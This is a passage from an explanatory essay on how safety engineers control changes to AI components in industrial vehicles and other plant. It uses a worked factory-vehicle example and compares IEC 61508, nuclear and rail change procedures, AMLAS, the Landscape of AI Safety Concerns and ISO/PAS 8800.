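| 2. Hazard log entry | Safety engineer | H-04: New cause, F-07. Current risk: one collision in 10,000 years, not tolerable. Status: open |
| 3. Choice of control | Safety engineer and AI specialist | Hard-wired safety scanner, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives |
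| 4. Safety requirement | Safety engineer | "The scanner shall always stop the vehicle before it touches a person standing in its path, whatever the navigation model commands" |
| 5. Change request | Engineering lead | CR-31: Fit the scanner to every vehicle. Reason: F-07 |
| 6. Impact analysis | Systems engineer | List of affected hazards, drawings, procedures, tests and claims |
| 7. Verification | Test engineer who did not design the change | Reports on stopping tests and shared-failure tests |
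| 8. Update | Safety engineer; a senior manager accepts the residual risk | Revised hazard log, safety case and baseline |

Chambers intends the adapted methods for traditional engineers working with AI specialists. This finding needs both because the safety engineer knows that layers must be independent but may not know which data the developers used to train the detector.

The log entry keeps the reference H-04 (the undetected person) because F-07 is a new cause of the same hazard. Once the safety engineer has recorded the risk as intolerable, the hall manager needs an interim limit until the change goes through, such as keeping the vehicles out of aisles where people walk.

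Several controls could deal with the finding. The developers could retrain the detector on different data, but they would have to show that the new data differ from the old in the ways that matter. Adding a second operator might let them claim separate credit for the stop button, but would add a salary to every shift. Fences would keep people away from the vehicles, except at the machines where people load and unload them. The scanner does not depend on training data, which is why some engineers prefer such guards.

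The requirement must specify a speed and a load before anyone can test it. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1.2 metres per second, the scanner and its relay take 0.3 seconds to react, and a fully loaded vehicle slows at 0.8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 1.26 metres, so a scanner that detects people 1.5 metres ahead would be good enough. But at 1.5 metres per second the vehicle needs 1.86 metres, and the same scanner would stop it too late. The change request must therefore include the speed limit as well as the scanner.

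### Whether the scanner is independent of the lidar layer

If the scanner fails one time in 100, independently of everything else, the estimate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 a year, well within the target. If it always fails when the lidar layer fails, the estimate stays at 0.0001, even though the factory would have paid for a scanner on every vehicle.

In the second scenario of Chambers's worksheet, a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path. Chambers credits both a safety laser scanner and the lidar layer, at 0.01 each, which gives an estimate of one collision in ten million years against a target of one in a million. Chambers counts the lidar layer separately because it has a different type of sensor and a different algorithm. This argument is fair when lidar is compared with a camera, but weaker when it is compared with a laser scanner, since both rely on reflected laser light and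 dust, mist or very dark clothing might affect both. Counting the two as one layer would raise the estimate to one collision in 100,000 years, ten times the target rate.

The same scenario also lists fences as a layer and assumes that someone enters the vehicle's path only once in ten years. If people enter so rarely because of the fences, the worksheet counts the fences twice.

For the drift scenario, the systems engineer can work out how much overlap is acceptable. To meet the target, the scanner must fail no more than 10% of the time when the lidar layer has already failed. Let *x* be the share of lidar failures that also defeat the scanner, and suppose the scanner fails in 1% of the other lidar failures. Then *x* + 0.01 × (1 − *x*) must be no more than 0.1, so *x* can be at most about 9%.

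During impact analysis, the engineer follows the trace links (by hand here, although some teams automate this) and also looks for effects with no link. HSE advises considering the whole plant, because a change can affect parts quite remote from it. Four of the items on the engineer's list might be:

- Sensors: The navigation model uses lidar too. If the redundant lidar layer takes its readings from the same unit, one dirty lens could defeat both, and the layer's credit would have to go.
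- Brakes: In the proposed design, the scanner sends its stop signal to the same brakes as every other layer.
- Loads: Harder stops could throw materials off the flatbed, a separate hazard in the log.
- Restarts: The remote operator has to restart a vehicle after each stop. Frequent false stops would leave less time to watch the other vehicles, which weakens the operator's layer.

The brakes are the most serious item. Chambers concentrated on AI-related hazards and did not consider hardware faults, so the calculation leaves out brake failure. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 demands, the navigation errors alone would lead to 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 collisions a year, which equals the whole target however many sensors the vehicle has. The engineer sends the request back, and the engineering lead revises it so that the scanner cuts motor power through its own relay and applies a separate spring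 brake.

Under HSE's guidance, competent senior staff should authorise a change only after technical investigation. A competent person other than the HAZOP chair should decide how much of the HAZOP to repeat. HSE also considers it good practice for several departments, such as operations, technical, safety and quality, to authorise new operating procedures, which at the factory would include the restart procedure. Operations staff are the most likely to know how often a false stop would interrupt their shift.

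### Testing the scanner

The test engineer first runs the vehicle at full speed and full load towards a dummy, with the navigation model commanded to keep going. If the vehicle stops in time in 299 out of 299 trials, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the scanner fails less than one time in 100, because a scanner that failed at least that often would pass every trial less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). The trials must resemble real encounters, so some dummies should be crouching and some should be in dark clothing.

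These trials do not test for shared failures, because the lidar layer would be working in nearly all of them. To test for shared failures, the engineer has to look for conditions that defeat the lidar layer, such as dust, mist and dark overalls, and check whether the scanner still stops the vehicle. Here, 29 successes in a row are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the scanner fails less than one time in 10 when the lidar layer has failed. If the scanner missed a dummy, the team would need to find the shared cause before running any more trials. This evidence is less certain than the stated confidence implies, because the engineer can test only the conditions that somebody has thought of.

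A scanner can also develop a hidden fault after the tests. In the 2016 talk, Chambers gave a simple formula for the average probability of failure on demand, which multiplies the yearly rate of dangerous undetected faults by half the interval between tests in years. With one such fault every 50 years and an annual test, the probability is 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. If maintenance staff let the interval lengthen to three years, the probability rises to 0.03, and the scanner no longer meets the figure in the safety case.

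### What changed in the safety case

After the tests, the safety engineer updates the hazard log, and the senior manager accepts the residual risk and approves the new baseline. H-04 stays open until someone confirms that every vehicle has a working scanner and that the operators have learned the restart procedure. HSE's list of HAZOP stages also includes a safety audit after a few months of operation, when the factory could count the false stops.

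The safety case changes in these places:

| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about H-04 | One collision in a million years, ten times better than the target | No more than one collision in 100,000 years, which meets the target with no margin |
| Claim about the anomaly detector | Fails one time in 10, independently of the model | No credit; the detector stays in use |
| Claim about operators | Two separate layers | One layer |
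| Claims about the scanner | None | Stops the vehicle before contact; fails less than one time in 10 when the lidar layer has failed |
| Assumptions | All layers fail independently | Speed stays at or below 1.2 metres per second; staff test the scanner every year; drift causes no more than 0.1 dangerous errors a year per vehicle |
| Evidence | Original LOPA worksheet | Revised worksheet; 299 stopping trials; 29 shared-failure trials; brake drawings and tests |

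The new claim about H-04 is weaker than the old one, even though the vehicle is safer, because the old figure depended on an untested assumption. The engineer could again claim one collision in a million years if the scanner and lidar layer were fully independent, but 29 trials are not enough to support that. The detection test report for the navigation model is still valid because the model has not changed and the scanner does not block its sensors.

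The assumption about drift matters because there is no margin left. If dangerous navigation errors became twice as frequent, collisions would too, and the vehicle would no longer meet its target. Chambers warns that drift keeps changing the risk, and that periodic or triggered reassessments can miss some of these changes.

One vehicle would make too few errors for anyone to notice a change in the error rate, but a fleet of 40 would make about four a year, which staff could count from the protection layers' logs. If the factory reviewed the safety case whenever the year's count reached nine, it would have a false alarm in only about 2% of years, but it would notice a doubled error rate in only about two years out of five. If it reviewed the case at six instead, it would notice the doubling in four years out of five, but it would have a false alarm in about one year out of five.

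## The view that existing change procedures are enough

The factory used an ordinary change procedure to fit its scanner, which is conventional equipment. Changing the navigation model is a harder test of that procedure. Suppose the model detects only 91% of crouching people. The developers add several thousand images of crouching workers to the training data and retrain the model, and the new version detects 97%. It uses the same sensors and computer and still sets the vehicle's steering and speed.

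Some safety engineers would treat the new version of the model as a replacement part. They would freeze the model so that it cannot learn while the vehicle is working, add the ways a learned component can fail to the ordinary hazard analysis, and put each new version through the modification procedure they already use for brakes and software.

### Freezing the model

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK professional body, gives the reason for freezing. In offline learning, engineers collect data without changing the working system, whereas in online learning the system adjusts itself in service. Online learning conflicts with conventional safety standards, which require an impact assessment and fresh verification after any change, before the system goes back into use. For example, a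 vehicle that learned on every shift would have to be assessed and verified again every night.

Online learning can also undermine protections that have not changed. Wiggins and Hume's slides for The 61508 Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, give the example of a pipeline controller that learns normal flow and pressure and adapts as they shift. The controller may start to call on the pipeline's safety system more often than the designers expected, so their assumptions hold only for a limited time.

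Nuclear engineers already have a rule that supports this view. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) was written to advise the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator. It quotes a principle that nobody should be able to alter a safety system's logic or data except through secured maintenance provisions under strict administrative control. The study suggests that the regulator could simply prohibit constantly adapting algorithms. If it allowed them, operators would have to update their safety cases much more often.

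### Extending the hazard analysis

The IET guide keeps established methods, such as HAZOP and fault trees, and adds four kinds of failure for the team to consider: inaccurate predictions, a shift in the data the model receives, unfairness, and uncertainty in the model. Unfairness can be a physical hazard, because a vehicle trained on images of people of only one ethnicity may fail to detect others. The guide recommends inviting a data scientist to the sessions, since the rest of the team may not be familiar with these failures.

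The team then traces each model failure through the software and the vehicle to a hazard. It should do this even where the model has no safety function, because a vehicle that is driven badly relies more often on its safety equipment. For example, if the retrained model takes corners more tightly, the scanner will have to stop the vehicle more often and will have more chances to fail.

### Law that sets goals

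British law fits this approach well. Most of the legislation that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so it applies to a learned model as it does to a forklift. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a trade press article, says HSE stated this position in January 2026 and interprets it to mean that AI is not a separate category of risk.

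HSE's own wording is more cautious. It wants to reach "a point where AI risk is no longer novel" and people manage it like any other risk, which implies that the risk is still novel. HSE expects to reach that point as benchmarks develop, and it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. The Act requires the factory to control the risk from the retrained model, but the factory has to look elsewhere for a way to assess the change.

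### The retrained model under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning, and modification is phase 15. According to the IET, engineers modifying a system begin with an impact analysis, then go back to the appropriate earlier phase and work forward again.

If the developers have only added images, the hazards and requirements probably stay the same. The team can return to phase 10, where engineers build the system, and repeat installation and validation. If the developers had retrained the model so that the vehicle could enter the loading yard, the team would have to return to phase 2, which defines the scope, and redo the hazard analysis for lorries, rain and slopes.

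For the vehicle's safety case, the impact analysis might find the following:

- As with any retraining, the detection test report no longer supports the claims about detection.
- The safety case assumes no more than 0.1 dangerous errors a year per vehicle. Nobody knows yet whether this is true of the new model.
- The safety case also assumes a speed of no more than 1.2 metres per second. If nothing except the model limits the speed, the new version might drive faster.
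- A model that notices more crouching people may also brake hard for more shadows, which would make a sliding load more likely.

The tests of the scanner, its relay and the spring brake remain valid, provided that the speed limit still holds.

### The retrained model under a nuclear licence

Licence Condition 22 of British nuclear site licences covers modifications. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Changes to safety-related software, temporary changes and the planned bypassing of interlocks also count.

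The site operator has to classify each modification by its safety significance, considering its credible consequences, the risks of carrying out the work, any hazards it adds, and how novel it is. More significant modifications get an independent assessment and go before a safety committee. Those in the top category usually need the regulator's approval in advance.

Suppose the same vehicle carries drums of radioactive waste around a store. Under the guide, a change belongs in the top category if it could substantially increase the radiological risk when "poorly conceived or executed". One example is a possible dose of more than 5 millisieverts off the site. The retrained model would need the fullest review if a ruptured drum could cause that dose, but would probably go in a lower category if the drums contained lightly contaminated overalls. Even then, it might need the fullest review if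 the operator wanted to rely on the new model and remove the scanner, because this would significantly alter the safety argument.

### The retrained model under the rail significance test

European railways assess risk by a common method under Regulation 402/2013. When a change affects safety, the proposer must first use expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa list the six criteria for this decision in *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*. A significant change requires the full risk assessment, from defining the system to demonstrating that it meets its safety requirements.

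The table shows how the criteria might apply if the vehicle worked in a railway depot and this were its fourth retraining.

| Criterion | Retrained model |
|---|---|
| Consequence: the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for barriers outside it | The vehicle kills a worker, though the scanner should normally stop it first |
| Novelty, for the industry or for the organisation | Low for the depot, which has done this three times before |
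| Complexity of the change | The request is short, but retraining may have altered numbers throughout the model |
| Monitoring: whether staff can watch the change in service and intervene | Partial. Scanner stops reveal some missed people, but not those above the beam |
| Reversibility: whether the depot can go back | Easy, if it keeps the old version and the sensors have not changed |
| Additionality: recent changes that nobody judged significant | Three earlier retrainings |

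The regulation gives these criteria no order or weighting, so two competent engineers could disagree. One might call the update minor because of the scanner and the stored copy of the old version. The other might point out that nobody has done a full assessment since before the first retraining. The second engineer has the better case, because restoring the old version is quick but only helps if someone notices the fault before it hurts anyone.

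A factory could use IEC 61508 to identify where its team should restart work, the nuclear categories to set how much independent review an update gets, and the rail test to determine whether the update needs a full risk assessment.

### What the procedures leave open

The study for ONR found that the regulator's safety principles are strong, but that their supporting guidance needs interpretation before anyone can usefully apply it to AI. One principle requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding" of their hazards. The study distinguishes understanding why a product took an action from predicting what it will do with a given input. According to the study, neither was feasible for most commercial AI products in 2021, so an inspector would have to decide what level of understanding was enough.

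Testing is a similar problem because the regulator expects a programme that checks every function. A scanner has a short list of functions, but the navigation model has to avoid people and objects in more situations than anyone could list. Operators also tend to justify the remaining risk by showing that they followed accepted standards, but the study found that standards for AI are less developed. According to the study, an operator would very likely have to show that the job needs a learned component at all.

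IET also accepts that there is a gap. Developers build AI with methods very different from those that the safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments to fill it. The guide summarises an approach from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that reinterprets the tables of IEC 61508 for learned models:

1. Apply the existing standards to every part of the system that can meet them.
2. Where that is impossible, find equivalent safety principles and justify the equivalence in the safety case.
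3. Where that is impossible too, keep the AI out of areas that affect safety.

The vehicle's lidar unit, its computer and the code that runs the model could follow existing standards. The training data would need equivalent principles, such as always giving the same type of object the same label. The scanner would have to handle whatever remained.

ISO and IEC published the report in January 2024. They had already approved work in September 2023 on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the report into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026. When IET wrote its guide, engineers had not agreed on what counted as a sufficient process for assuring AI. Existing procedures can therefore specify when the factory should retest a model and who must approve it, but they give much less guidance on how much testing is enough.

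### What companies report doing

These procedures can catch a model update only if companies apply them to AI. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors. An anonymous survey in late 2024 supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff contributed others. An automated classifier, which was right about 84% of the time, sorted them by purpose:

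| Purpose | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment, including vehicles | 21.0% |
| Monitoring of workers | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | about 33% |

Companies reported controls that would suit the factory, such as human approval for safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, tests before deployment, performance monitoring and automatic shutdown. Change control was not among them. This is weak evidence that companies neglect it, because the survey asked how they kept their systems reliable and unbiased, not what they did when a model changed. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

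For computer vision, 23.5% of the answers about the type of AI technology were "don't know". Chambers and colleagues suggest that many companies buy complete camera systems without realising they contain a neural network. Such a company is unlikely to file a change request when the supplier updates the network.

About a quarter of the uses involved generating safety documents, including risk assessments. Respondents worried that people would rely too much on AI and lose their expertise. Change control depends on that expertise. A generated document could easily miss a side effect, such as how moving the lidar affected the training data.

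### Small edits with large effects

Grading a change makes sense if engineers can predict roughly how far its effects will spread. They usually can when the change is to a bracket or a threshold. Retraining a model is less predictable. Adding training images of crouching people, for example, might affect how the model responds to a trolley or to someone carrying a box. Researchers have measured such side effects, and their size is very important to this dispute.

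Supporters of existing procedures can answer that the nuclear categories and the rail test both consider what could happen if a change went wrong, and that neither grades a change by the size of the edit. An engineer who cannot tell how far the effects of retraining spread should assume that they reach everything the model does, and retest all of it. This makes the impact analysis less precise, but it still saves work because it shows that the scanner and the spring brake have not changed.

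The procedures also guard against many small changes adding up. ONR tells inspectors to check the combined effect of modifications and to check that operators do not inappropriately split a high-category change into smaller ones. The rail test's additionality criterion serves the same purpose.

Suppose the factory accepts any new version whose detection rate for crouching people is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. After six updates, detection could fall from 97% to 94%, which doubles the number of people missed. No single drop would look alarming, because chance alone typically moves the result of a 1,000-image test by about half a point. IET recommends automated tests against the original pass criteria, which would catch the decline because those criteria don't change with each update. The factory should keep some test images hidden from the developers, who might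 otherwise tune the model to the test.

This is a good answer to the worry about grading, but it commits the factory to repeating all the model's tests after every retraining, however minor the reason.

### Changes that nobody requests

Nobody files a change request when the winter sun starts to shine through the loading door or when workers switch to darker overalls. These changes may make the model perform much worse, even though its files are identical to the approved ones.

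Industrial plant changes even when nobody modifies it, because pipes corrode and springs weaken. Nuclear licences deal with this through separate conditions. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) includes one on periodic review and another on examination, inspection, maintenance and testing. IET similarly recommends that operators monitor the data in use and, if they find unanticipated drift, retrain and retest the model and update the safety case before the system goes back into operation.

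The guide also suggests that the hall manager give a short talk at the start of each shift about the lighting, the layout and what people are wearing, much as building crews often discuss current site conditions before starting work. Engineers should find the cause of any drift before retraining, because an attacker may be feeding the system misleading data to influence the next version.

Drift is only partly comparable to corrosion. An engineer can measure how fast a pipe is thinning and choose an inspection interval to match, whereas new overalls can affect the model overnight, and a yearly review might find the problem eleven months late. Existing procedures can handle drift if monitoring triggers a change request, as the weekly miss count does in the drift entry. But someone still has to decide what to count and where to set the limit, and the three procedures do not cover those decisions.

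### More updates than a change board can review

The people who approve change requests, often called a change board, have limited time. Suppose it takes the factory three weeks to retest a new model, update the safety case and review the results. One update a year is manageable, but monthly updates would take 36 weeks, and the board also has to review changes to brakes, sensors and layouts. Its members might start approving updates without reading them properly.

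The simplest reply is that the factory could take two updates a year and skip the rest. IET says that for conventional safety systems constant change is "neither desirable nor practicable", because engineers must fully verify each change, including its side effects. Automated tests would shorten the three weeks. The factory could also track how many modifications are complete but not formally closed, a measure that ONR recommends to inspectors. If that number keeps rising, the organisation is probably falling behind.

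With two updates a year, though, a better detector of crouching people could sit unused for nearly six months while workers face a risk that it would reduce. Security fixes are even more urgent. IET wants operators to apply them regularly and in line with their rules for rechecking safety after a change, but these two aims can conflict. If the supplier controls the timing of updates, the factory may have no choice about when to take them.

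Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because some evidence takes time to collect. The factory would need about 30 vehicle-years of use without a dangerous error to show from that experience, with 95% confidence, that a model makes no more than 0.1 such errors per vehicle per year. Its 40 vehicles would take nine months to accumulate that much use. If the factory replaces a version after a month, that version will have only about 3.3 vehicle-years of use, so the safety case would have to rely on evidence from earlier versions, on other kinds of test, or on the scanner.

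## The view that a learned component needs its own safety argument

A factory that follows IEC 61508 knows when it has to retest its navigation model after retraining, but it still has to decide which tests to run, on which images, and what score is good enough. Some researchers think the factory needs a separate safety argument to settle these questions. The argument would cover the model's requirements, data, training and tests, and would then become part of the safety case for the whole vehicle.

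In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that established software assurance methods do not apply to learned components, because developers build these components in a completely different way. A data set replaces most of the specification, and developers do much of the work that matters for safety in steps that ordinary software development doesn't have, such as labelling images.

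*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what anyone has specified. Closing it by testing alone would take a very large number of tests. If a requirement allows one dangerous miss in every 100,000 encounters with people, the factory would need about 300,000 test encounters without a dangerous miss, in a realistic mix of lighting, clothing and loads, to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. Developers therefore need other evidence, and an argument for why all of it together is enough.

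### The six stages of AMLAS

One method for writing this argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It is mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples. The team works through six stages alongside development and fills in a GSN template at each stage to produce one part of the argument.

| Stage | What the team starts with | What the team produces |
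|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's job | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Component requirements; the system and environment descriptions | Requirements that developers can test a model against; a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements and reasons for them; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how staff made the data; validation results |
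| 4. Training | Model requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Verification results; reasons why the verification data are suitable |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system and environment descriptions; the specification of the computer it will run on | A log of deployment assumptions; a report on the computer and software; integration test plan and results |

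Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs on video. In scoping, the team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles it could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It also considers how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames the car's decision software needs, and how far the car takes to stop on a bad road. This leads to three requirements for the detector:

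- It shall detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign that does not exist shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate could mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software must wait until several frames agree. If testers average the 95% figure over all signs, a detector could pass while never detecting one sign in 20, for instance because a branch partly covers it.

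In the requirements stage, the team translates all this into mean average precision, a score that developers use for image models. The score falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or draws its box in the wrong place. The example sets a minimum of 0.90. Because one score mixes three kinds of error, the team has to show that a model with 0.90 meets all three requirements. The score measures position by how much the detector's box overlaps the correct one in the image, so someone must calculate real distances from the video and check that an error of more than 1.2 metres counts as a failure. The model must also reach 0.90 in rain, fog, glare, and bright or dark surroundings, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

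The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car is for British roads, so staff remove the signs that Britain does not use. They also check a random sample of the labels. Completeness is the hardest. The team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obscured signs and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations, though not all are viable. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

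During training, developers record their decisions and reasons, such as why they started from a network built for an autonomous truck. If several candidate models pass the internal tests, the team picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

Verification has to be independent of development, and it uses images that played no part in it. These images are deliberately difficult, such as one of a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. In an illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. The team can use this as evidence only if it works out what thickness of real fog 0.5 corresponds to, and whether the car will meet thicker fog.

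Finally, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The deployment stage also applies to later updates.

The example is hypothetical, so it shows how to build the argument but not whether a detector built this way is safer. Other groups have applied AMLAS to real designs, including one for pedestrian emergency braking. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS with case studies.

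### Where the model's argument joins the system's

System safety requirements enter AMLAS in the scoping stage, where the top claim is that the component satisfies the requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. This claim depends on an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers identified those requirements correctly. If they never realised that workers lean out of the racks, the navigation model could pass all six stages and still hit a worker.

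York's companion to AMLAS for the whole system is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two fit together. A team uses SACE to argue that the system is safe both within its operating domain and when it leaves it, and to derive safety requirements from each hazardous scenario. The team then applies AMLAS to the requirements that the model must meet.

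Their example is a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images. Another hazard is false alarms, which must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. The image model cannot meet all of these requirements alone. For example, it does not control when the satellite passes overhead, so the engineers have to divide the three hours among the orbit, the model and the ground station.

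A hazard can also lead developers to change the training itself. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers added a penalty to the loss function for any change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and also changed one of the model's inputs. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. An engineer can trace this hazard to one term in the loss function, which is about as close as a learned model allows to tracing a hazard to a line of code. The comparison with clinicians does not show that patients would have done better.

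AMLAS requires trace links from system hazards, through the overall safety requirements, to the requirements on the model, but it leaves the hazard analysis to the system's safety engineers. Paterson and colleagues say that for more complete assurance, a team must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or a standard for the team's industry.

### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

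AMLAS does not assume that models have any particular weaknesses. Schnitzer and colleagues, most of them at Siemens or the Technical University of Munich, start from the weaknesses. They call each one an AI safety concern, meaning an underlying issue specific to AI that may make a system less safe. Their method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, has four steps:

1. List the concerns. Safety engineers, AI specialists and people who know the application start from published lists, remove what does not apply and add anything missing.
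2. Break each concern down until someone can measure it. "Lack of robustness" is too broad. For a train it might become poor detection in fog, which is not usually a concern inside a factory.
3. Write verifiable requirements, which must be either true or false. Many contain a threshold. Where nothing can be measured, the requirement might be that a set number of independent experts have approved a decision.
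4. Apply metrics and mitigations at the right point in the model's life. If a requirement is false, the team fixes the problem and measures again until it is true.

The case study covers one component of a driverless regional train, a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The team scores the detector by "intersection over union", which is the number of pixels that both the detector and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks as track. If the label has 1,000 track pixels and the detector marks 900 of them plus 100 others, the score is 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.82.

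Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns, which produce ten rows:

| Concern | Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Metric or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | Sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines (VR1.1.1) | Labelling guidelines |
| Inaccurate data labels | Sound labelling process | The project tests labelling staff on the guidelines (VR1.1.2) | Knowledge test |
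| Inaccurate data labels | Labels checked and their effect measured | A human inspector reviews more than x% of labels (VR1.2.1) | Inspection of a sample |
| Inaccurate data labels | Labels checked and their effect measured | Inaccurate labels change performance by no more than ε (VR1.2.2) | Label sensitivity analysis |
| Inaccurate data labels | Automatic detection of bad labels | Staff revise or remove every image with a label score below v (VR1.3) | Confident learning, a statistical check for inconsistent labels |
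| Problems with synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference in performance is no more than ε (VR2.1) | Performance comparison |
| Problems with synthetic data | Similar activity inside the model for both | The difference in activity patterns is no more than ε (VR2.2) | Neural activation metric |
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks not relevant | Experts approve a written argument for leaving attacks out (VR3.1) | Written argument |
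| Lack of robustness | Robustness to conditions in the operating domain | Performance is at least v in every listed condition (VR3.2) | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | No unknown weaknesses | Performance is at least v on examples from a search for new weaknesses (VR3.3) | Counterfactual analysis |

The first seven rows belong to data collection and preparation, and the last three to modelling. Each x, ε and v stands for a separate threshold that the project team must set in advance. Schnitzer and colleagues give no numbers because they think the right values depend on the application, and they name threshold-setting as a subject for further research.

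For the label sensitivity analysis, developers train two models of the same kind, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately degraded labels, and compare them on accurately labeled test images. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because the model is more likely to learn them. For example, one person might label only the metal rails while another labels the whole track.

The project left out attacks because its risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely. The factory might not accept that argument, since Chambers's worksheet for a similar vehicle gave an attack the highest severity score of any failure.

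### From one row to the safety case

In each row, the concern is a type of finding, the metric or mitigation is its remedy, and the sub-goal becomes a claim in the safety case. The evidence must meet the verifiable requirement to support that claim.

The factory could write a row for the compliance auditor's finding that nobody recorded who approved the image labels. The numbers here are illustrative:

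| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | No record of who approved the image labels |
| Concern | Inaccurate data labels |
| Claim | Labels of crouching people are accurate enough for the detection tests |
| Verifiable requirement | Someone who did not label the images has checked at least 20% of those showing crouching people and found errors in no more than 1% |
| Remedy | Inspect a random sample; if the requirement is false, relabel all the images and inspect a new sample |
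| Evidence | Signed inspection report, attached to the detection test report |
| Hazard | H-04: vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected |

Schnitzer and colleagues suggest columns for the concern, the stage in the model's life, the requirement, the remedy and the system component. They don't suggest one for the hazard, so the factory should add one. Without it, an engineer who changed the labelling process could find the affected requirement but not the accident it helps to prevent.

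### What the driverless train project could and could not show

The track detector comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. The project drew its safety case in GSN, according to *safe train ai as train conductor on regional railways* by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led that work. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports how the project dealt with a list of about 20 concerns for the function that detects obstacles on the line.

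They found usable methods for most of the list. Performance and robustness tests can address concerns about the model, such as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Statistical checks can find bias and gaps in the data. Reviews and documents provide the evidence on poor design choices and untrustworthy data sources. The team can test the hardware by measuring how quickly the model responds on the train's own computer. It can also run the function in "shadow mode" on trains in normal service to see how it performs in real conditions.

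The project also could not show that the gap between synthetic and real images was harmless, though methods exist for measuring it. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had shown this. They had no way to show that the model was reliable in corner cases (rare and difficult situations). Doing so would require methods for finding such situations and a reliable detector for scenes unlike anything in the training data. The project did not address uncertainty in the model.

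The problem with synthetic data also weakens other evidence in the argument. Real images of every kind of bad weather are scarce, so the track detector's robustness tests use real images that developers have altered to imitate it. If nobody can show that imitation fog is close enough to real fog, a pass on VR3.2 is weaker evidence than it appears. Zeller and Schnitzer nevertheless include robustness among the concerns that existing methods can address.

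### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires for road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024). It covers safety-related AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough to be safe.

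*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies two standards in its case study of a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle's electronics as a whole, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. ISO 21448 was unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write an assurance argument for the AI system and derive AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources for these requirements, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses discovered in use. Data sets have their own life cycle, from safety analysis to maintenance. The specification also covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, retraining, and re-approval.

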